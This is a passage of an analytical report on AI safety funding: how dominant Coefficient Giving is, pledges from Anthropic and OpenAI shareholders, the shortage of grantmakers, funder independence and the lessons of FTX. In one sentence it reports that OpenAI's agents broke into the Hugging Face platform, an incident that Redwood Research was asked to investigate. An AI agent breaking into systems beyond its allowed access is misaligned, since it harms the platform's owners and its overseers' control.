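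Despite these faults, the table fits poorly with the restraint hypothesis. If other funders had felt obliged to fill a gap left by the dominant funder, they should have given less when it expanded. Instead, their combined giving is expected to rise from about $157 million to about $850 million, or to about $620 million on the cautious figures. New wealth and growing concern about AI could be raising everyone's giving and hiding some crowding out, but any crowding out has been too weak to stop the rise.

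### One large funder or two?

A falling share need not mean that the field has stopped depending on one funder. In a public discussion in July 2026, published by Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger said he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in spending the new fortunes. He thought well under half of the money would follow advice from organizations like his. Roughly half belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, which would make its own decisions, and some individual donors would not listen to Coefficient Giving at all.

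Berger was talking about philanthropy as a whole, and noted that Coefficient Giving was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025. In AI safety, however, it is by far the largest funder, and on the November figures the next-largest will give a quarter as much.

Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice as big. He worries most that a single program officer's decision can determine whether a group survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Even excellent grantmakers have blind spots, and a second team with its own money could support a good project that the first had rejected. Relying on one funder also leaves a field exposed to a scandal or a fall in that funder's wealth, as the collapse of FTX showed.

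Size brings practical problems too. An organization set up to examine $100 million grants may be too slow for a new group that needs $100,000 before its money runs out. Lewars also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving's total has roughly doubled in 2026, and its AI safety commitments are on course to nearly triple, so his limit looks too strict for a single cause. It may be more realistic for an organization that has to grow that much every year.

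At the Asterisk event, the political theorist Rob Reich gave a reason for donors to keep using organizations like Coefficient Giving. He has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their fortunes within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three by themselves. Giving through an existing grantmaker lets them do all three. However, if most choose the same one, they create the concentration Lewars fears.

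Lewars sets out several objections to his own proposal. New foundations might hire grantmakers away from existing ones, since few people have the experience. They might recruit from the same circles and reach the same conclusions. Their early grants would probably be worse, and two funders that didn't coordinate could pay for the same project twice.

Lewars is most concerned about harmful projects, since they can get funded if just one funder misjudges them. Suppose each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing a particular dangerous idea. The chance that someone backs it is 10% with one funder, 19% with two and 79% with fifteen. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen large funders and thinks they could prevent most mistakes by comparing notes, whereas a lone funder has no peer to point out its errors. Comparing notes works well for two or three funders, but a dozen would have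 to consult so closely to avoid harm that they might lose much of the independence he wants.

Lewars advises donors and manages a fund, so he would gain if donors followed his advice, as he acknowledges. The dominant funder's slowness on technical safety research still supports his argument about blind spots. Coefficient Giving has started to hand some decisions to others. BlueDot has taken over its grants for people changing careers, and Moskovitz's money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund went through that fund's own evaluators. These arrangements add independent judgment, but the recipients still depend on the same fortune.

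Lewars would create a second large funder from new money. He does not argue for restraint or want Coefficient Giving to shrink. He sees the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and the trust that helps govern Anthropic as the only possible donors with enough wealth to match Good Ventures. For smaller donors, he suggests building up grantmakers that already give tens of millions of dollars a year, so that some can grow to give hundreds of millions.

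## Whether expected giving makes the underfunding claim moot

Gifts funded by AI company shares can't change whether AI safety was underfunded in the past. If a researcher left the field in 2023 because no one would pay her salary, an Anthropic employee's donation in 2027 comes too late to keep her. The underfunding claim is weaker now because Coefficient Giving is on course to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, but some kinds of work are still short of money. In future, mainstream research could have all the money it can use, while groups that criticize AI companies or can't accept their money stay underfunded.

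### Why money may no longer be the problem

The expected gifts are far larger than anything donors have yet spent on AI safety. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much of Anthropic's value will eventually pay for good AI safety work.

| Owners | Share of the company | Part of their stake that goes to good AI safety work | Share of Anthropic's value |
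|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | 17% | 1.7% |
| Staff | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| Investors | 65% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The author calls these figures quick guesses and rounds the total down to 7%. At Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share, 7% is worth about $98 billion.

The post also estimates that funding AI safety nonprofits until AI far surpasses humans would cost only about $7 billion in today's money. It assumes that the nonprofits spend $1.5 billion a year now, that their spending grows by 60% a year, and that donors' investments double every year. Because the investments grow faster than the spending, each year's spending costs less in today's money than the previous year's. On these figures, donors have about 14 times what the nonprofits need.

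Investments rarely double every year. If they grew by 10% a year instead, five years of spending would cost about $18 billion in today's money, and each further year would cost more than the last. Even so, $98 billion would last about nine years.

But the author argues that donors are spending too little now, and that they could later use tens of billions of dollars to buy computing power for AI systems that do safety research. Donors may not be able to buy that much computing power or use it well. If they can, AI safety might still be short of money even with $100 billion available.

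### Too few people to give the money away

The other reason to think the claim is out of date is that AI safety may lack grantmakers and projects more than money. Julian Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The estimate rose to between 70 and 90 when he included managers, advisers and people in similar jobs.

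If donors give about $1.6 billion in 2026, each of those 30 to 60 people is responsible for roughly $27 million to $53 million. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It says that when it hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw his team reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. Staff also had ideas for new projects that they never explored. The organization has since paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so staff could spend more time helping to start projects.

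This suggests that extra money would achieve little without more grantmakers. But it also means that good projects went unfunded, as the underfunding claim holds. The dominant funder could afford to support them but did not because it had too few staff.

The growth of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team supports both readings. The team tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 (another count gives $46 million and $157 million). The organization estimates that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. Even then, the team had only three people investigating grants.

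If the team had already been funding nearly all the best projects in 2024, the extra $100 million should have gone to weaker ones. Karnofsky's rough intuition was that ten times the money would do only twice the good. On that assumption, the good done per dollar should have fallen by nearly 60%. It held steady instead, which suggests that many equally good projects had gone unfunded.

That evidence is limited because the organization was judging its own grants and the field may have improved between the two years. Open Philanthropy's Peter Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had constrained its technical safety spending. But when staff looked into what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent grants were ready to make.

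According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving and other funders still receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, such as policy advice in neglected countries and software to protect AI models from theft. More money alone won't produce those applications, but more grantmakers might, since they can look for founders and help them plan.

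The blogger Scott Alexander, who has assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled that Coefficient Giving found grantmaking so hard. He named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already directs millions of dollars to groups like these, using evaluators who work for only a month or two.

A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that a good group can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, which is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. It may be able to use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Or it may be waiting for someone to assess its request. Only the last reason is a shortage of grantmakers, while in the first two cases money is still scarce, at least from other donors or for projects that just miss the standard.

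Alexander also asked Hazell why organizations with so many bright applicants didn't hire more of them. Hazell said the main shortage was of experienced people who could set strategy and manage others. Organizations were also cautious about giving new staff power over large sums, and he thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly. From late 2022 to late 2025, its staff working on catastrophic risks grew by a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

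Hazell argued that hiring grantmakers would also bring in money, because donors are more willing to give when someone can find and check projects for them. If so, the shortage of grantmakers is one reason AI safety receives less money than it could use.

### From pledges to yearly grants

Pledged money funds AI safety work only after the donor keeps the pledge, chooses AI safety over other causes and pays the money out. The table below converts the pledged sum into yearly AI safety grants by multiplying it by a rate for each step.

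| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged sum | $178 billion | $398 billion |
| Share that donors commit to charity | 50% | 90% |
| Share of that for AI safety | 10% | 25% |
| Share paid out each year | 5% | 10% |
| **AI safety grants per year** | **$445 million** | **$9 billion** |

The low pledged sum covers Anthropic's founders, its employees and the company's match, all valued at $83 a share. The high sum adds the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about $220 billion, bringing the total close to the $400 billion that Berger used at the Asterisk event in July. Both sums leave out Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, whose main example of a problem to address is unemployment.

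The rates for keeping pledges are assumptions. Donors would reach the 50% rate if Anthropic's employees kept all their promises and its founders gave only a fifth of what they pledged. They would reach 90% if the OpenAI Foundation used its whole stake for charity and Anthropic's donors gave about four-fifths of what they pledged. The Giving Pledge, whose signers have promised since 2010 to give away most of their fortunes, offers a reason for caution. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, describe follow-through on it as "underwhelming."

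The 10% share for AI safety is also an assumption, meant to allow for competition from other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that one campaign against factory farming raised $2.3 million, while its organizers held dinners at AI companies to discuss animal welfare with employees. The 25% figure is based on the OpenAI Foundation, which planned to give about $1 billion in 2026. Manifund expected about $250 million of that to go to AI resilience, which is broader than AI safety.

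The low payout rate is the legal minimum for private foundations in the United States. The high rate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, whose widely read May 2026 essay forecast a wave of AI philanthropy. Berger thought 10% was reasonable because these donors may spend faster than earlier ones.

Donor-advised funds, which will hold the employees' gifts, tend to pay out faster than foundations. Berger put the average payout at around 20% a year. Allardice and Goldberg put it at about 25%, but noted that much of this money moves to other donor-advised funds. The average also includes accounts that pay out nothing, and providers usually charge fees on the money they hold, so they gain nothing when a donor gives it away. At 20%, the low estimate would rise to about $1.8 billion a year.

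Forecasts for giving to all causes differ almost as much. Ransohoff expected $40 billion to $100 billion a year. Berger warned that the range of possible outcomes was far wider than her $40 billion figure suggested, and told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving would become.

The sceptics start from how much rich people have given in the past. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) supports the position of Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly and says the very rich usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. The article also cites the view that almost no major billionaires besides MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney have consistently given away 10% or more a year. Rob Reich, the political theorist who debated Berger, puts the usual rate at 1% to 1.5%. At that rate, $400 billion would produce only $4 billion to $6 billion a year for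 all causes.

These historical rates already allow for rich people who give little or nothing, so they should replace both the follow-through and payout rates in the table. Using 1.2% this way gives between $214 million and $1.2 billion a year for AI safety.

But the sceptics' rate may be too low for the OpenAI Foundation, which already owns its shares. Berger suspects the foundation will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out at least 5% a year. That would be $11 billion a year on $220 billion, spread across all causes. If a quarter went to AI resilience, the foundation would give more to that work each year than all donors are expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

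Forecasts of giving have also risen with Anthropic's share price. When the company was worth about $60 billion, one rough calculation put yearly giving by its founders and employees at $90 million before the match. At the IPO price, the same percentages imply about $2.1 billion a year.

The low estimate is less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026, so it would not make the underfunding claim moot. The high estimate would bring total AI safety giving to more than $10 billion a year, which is probably more than the field could soon use well.

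Spending an extra $9 billion a year would take about 300 more grantmakers if each directed $30 million. If their number grew from 60, Hazell's upper estimate, as slowly as Coefficient Giving's staff did after 2022, reaching 360 would take six to eight years. Fewer grantmakers would be needed if more grants were as large as the $160 million for Resolution.

### Will it arrive in time?

Some of the people making these pledges expect AI to change the world before they have given most of the money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Clark had thought 2028 was the more likely year for this to become possible, but now thinks it is 2027. Most Anthropic employees can't sell their shares until spring 2027, and the founders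 may have to wait until November.

A slow payout would make the delay worse. In the low estimate, donors set aside $8.9 billion for AI safety, more than the $7 billion that nonprofits need, according to the LessWrong post. But at 5% a year, they would pay out only about $2 billion of it in the first five years. If transformative AI arrived during that time, most of the money would still be in investment accounts.

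Reich pointed out that people who expect AI to bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years have good reason to give quickly, because there may be less need for charity afterward. That may be true, but the same donors have demanding jobs and little time to choose grants. They can easily put off the decision, since they get the tax deduction when they put shares into a donor-advised fund, before choosing any grants.

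Coefficient Giving's early spending better addresses the timing problem, because it lets organizations grow before the new money arrives. But it helps only groups that Coefficient Giving is willing and able to support. A campaign group that Good Ventures won't fund still has to wait for the new donors or find another funder.

### Money that some groups can't use

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews companies' safety claims. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it has generally been much stricter in practice, and has turned down donations so that it stays impartial and is seen as impartial.

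Other groups have different policies on money from the AI industry. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations even from individual employees of the leading companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from such employees.

New donors can help a group like METR without giving it money. Suppose Good Ventures gives $10 million each to an auditor and a university lab, and each could use $20 million in total. If Anthropic employees gave $20 million to the lab, Good Ventures could move its $10 million from the lab to the auditor. Both groups would then have $20 million, and the auditor would have taken no money from the companies it examines.

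This works only if Good Ventures agrees to move the money and the auditor is willing to depend on it so heavily. Large donors with no connection to AI companies are also hard to find. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's main funders, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

Political work faces legal limits too. US foundations can't support candidates, and tax law tightly restricts how much lobbying they can fund. A donor-advised fund is part of a charity, so employees can't use the money in it for election campaigns. Nora, the Anthropic employee in the earlier example, could turn shares worth $4 million into $16 million for research, but she would have to pay for political work from the shares she kept.

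Many people are evidently willing to do so. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that committees supporting AI safety had become a major source of election money and that their donors included OpenAI and Anthropic employees. One group, Guardrails Alliance, announced $1.65 million in new donations, and another, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

Their main opponent, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president. It reported no new donations that quarter but still had more than $20 million. Money for election campaigns therefore looks less scarce than the legal limits suggest. Groups that lobby between elections may find it harder to raise money because they must ask for large gifts without an urgent race to attract attention.

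### Critics of the AI companies

Donors may not want to fund critics of their employer, even when they legally can. One participant in the discussion that includes *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* expected most Anthropic money to pay for inoffensive research that AI companies were already doing, and said it would be unlikely to prevent human extinction.

Another participant replied that Anthropic's leaders seemed to favor slightly slower progress. The company has written that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and it plans research on how developers could check whether others had stopped. The critic answered that Anthropic was acting more like a company trying to placate worried people while it kept racing.

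The critic later made the narrower, more defensible claim that Anthropic's donors will sincerely prefer to fund research because they are more optimistic than their critics about making AI safe without a pause. Someone who thinks a pause is the best hope could then consider AI safety underfunded no matter how many billions went to research.

Grantees may also change their behavior to attract this money. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that groups hoping for gifts from Anthropic staff might mislead those donors or keep quiet about the company's faults. Transformer cites a commenter's warning that groups accepting such gifts could lose credibility with the public, even if their work is sound.

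Shareholders in AI companies sometimes fund the companies' critics. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gave about $1 million to PauseAI Global in 2026. If employees pay for more of the research, donors like him could give more to campaigners, much as Good Ventures could move money to the auditor. But the critics' survival would then depend on a few people.

### If AI shares fall together

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. For example, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood relies on funding from Coefficient Giving, which hopes to raise much more from people who own shares in AI companies.

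Every figure in the estimate above rises and falls with share prices. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the low estimate would drop to about $220 million a year. Other donors might not be able to make up the difference, since Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, whose parent company has also invested heavily in AI, and Macroscopic Ventures also invested in Anthropic.

Donors can reduce this risk by selling. The LessWrong post argues that AI safety donors own far too much Anthropic stock and should sell most of it as soon as they can. It adds that money may do more good if Anthropic fails, partly because other donors would have less. A donor who had diversified could then support groups that had lost their funding.

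A crash might also mean that AI was progressing more slowly than investors expected, which would give safety researchers more time. But prices could fall just as far if competition wiped out AI companies' profits while the technology kept improving. AI safety would then have less money when it needed money most.

### The FTX Future Fund

Many AI safety groups have already lost a major funder without warning. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments across all its causes.

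FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. No public breakdown seems to show how much of the $132 million the fund had already paid. Groups that had received their money could still lose it, because the people handling FTX's bankruptcy could try to recover it for the exchange's creditors.

Some people had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organizations because money seemed plentiful. A participant in a later discussion guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly career decisions they would not have made without FTX. After the fund collapsed, more people competed for less money, so each had to meet a higher standard.

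After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, invited applications from groups left short of money. But it also paused most new grants in AI safety and related areas while it decided how much to raise its standard for funding. Different donors' fortunes can also fall at the same time. Meta's shares lost more than half their value in 2022, which reduced Moskovitz's wealth in the same year that FTX's money disappeared.

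Gifts of Anthropic shares should be safer in several ways. Bankman-Fried built his fortune on fraud, whereas Anthropic earns revenue from a real product. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, no one would claw back donations of shares that employees had earned legitimately. Thousands of employees will also make their own decisions about giving, while the Future Fund depended on one small group at FTX. Anthropic is now a public company, so donor-advised funds will be able to sell its shares once the rules allow.

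Much of the expected money is still only a promise. A charity that hires ten people because a founder has pledged billions takes much the same risk as the groups that relied on FTX. It would take far less risk by waiting until an employee's fund has sold the shares and paid the grant.
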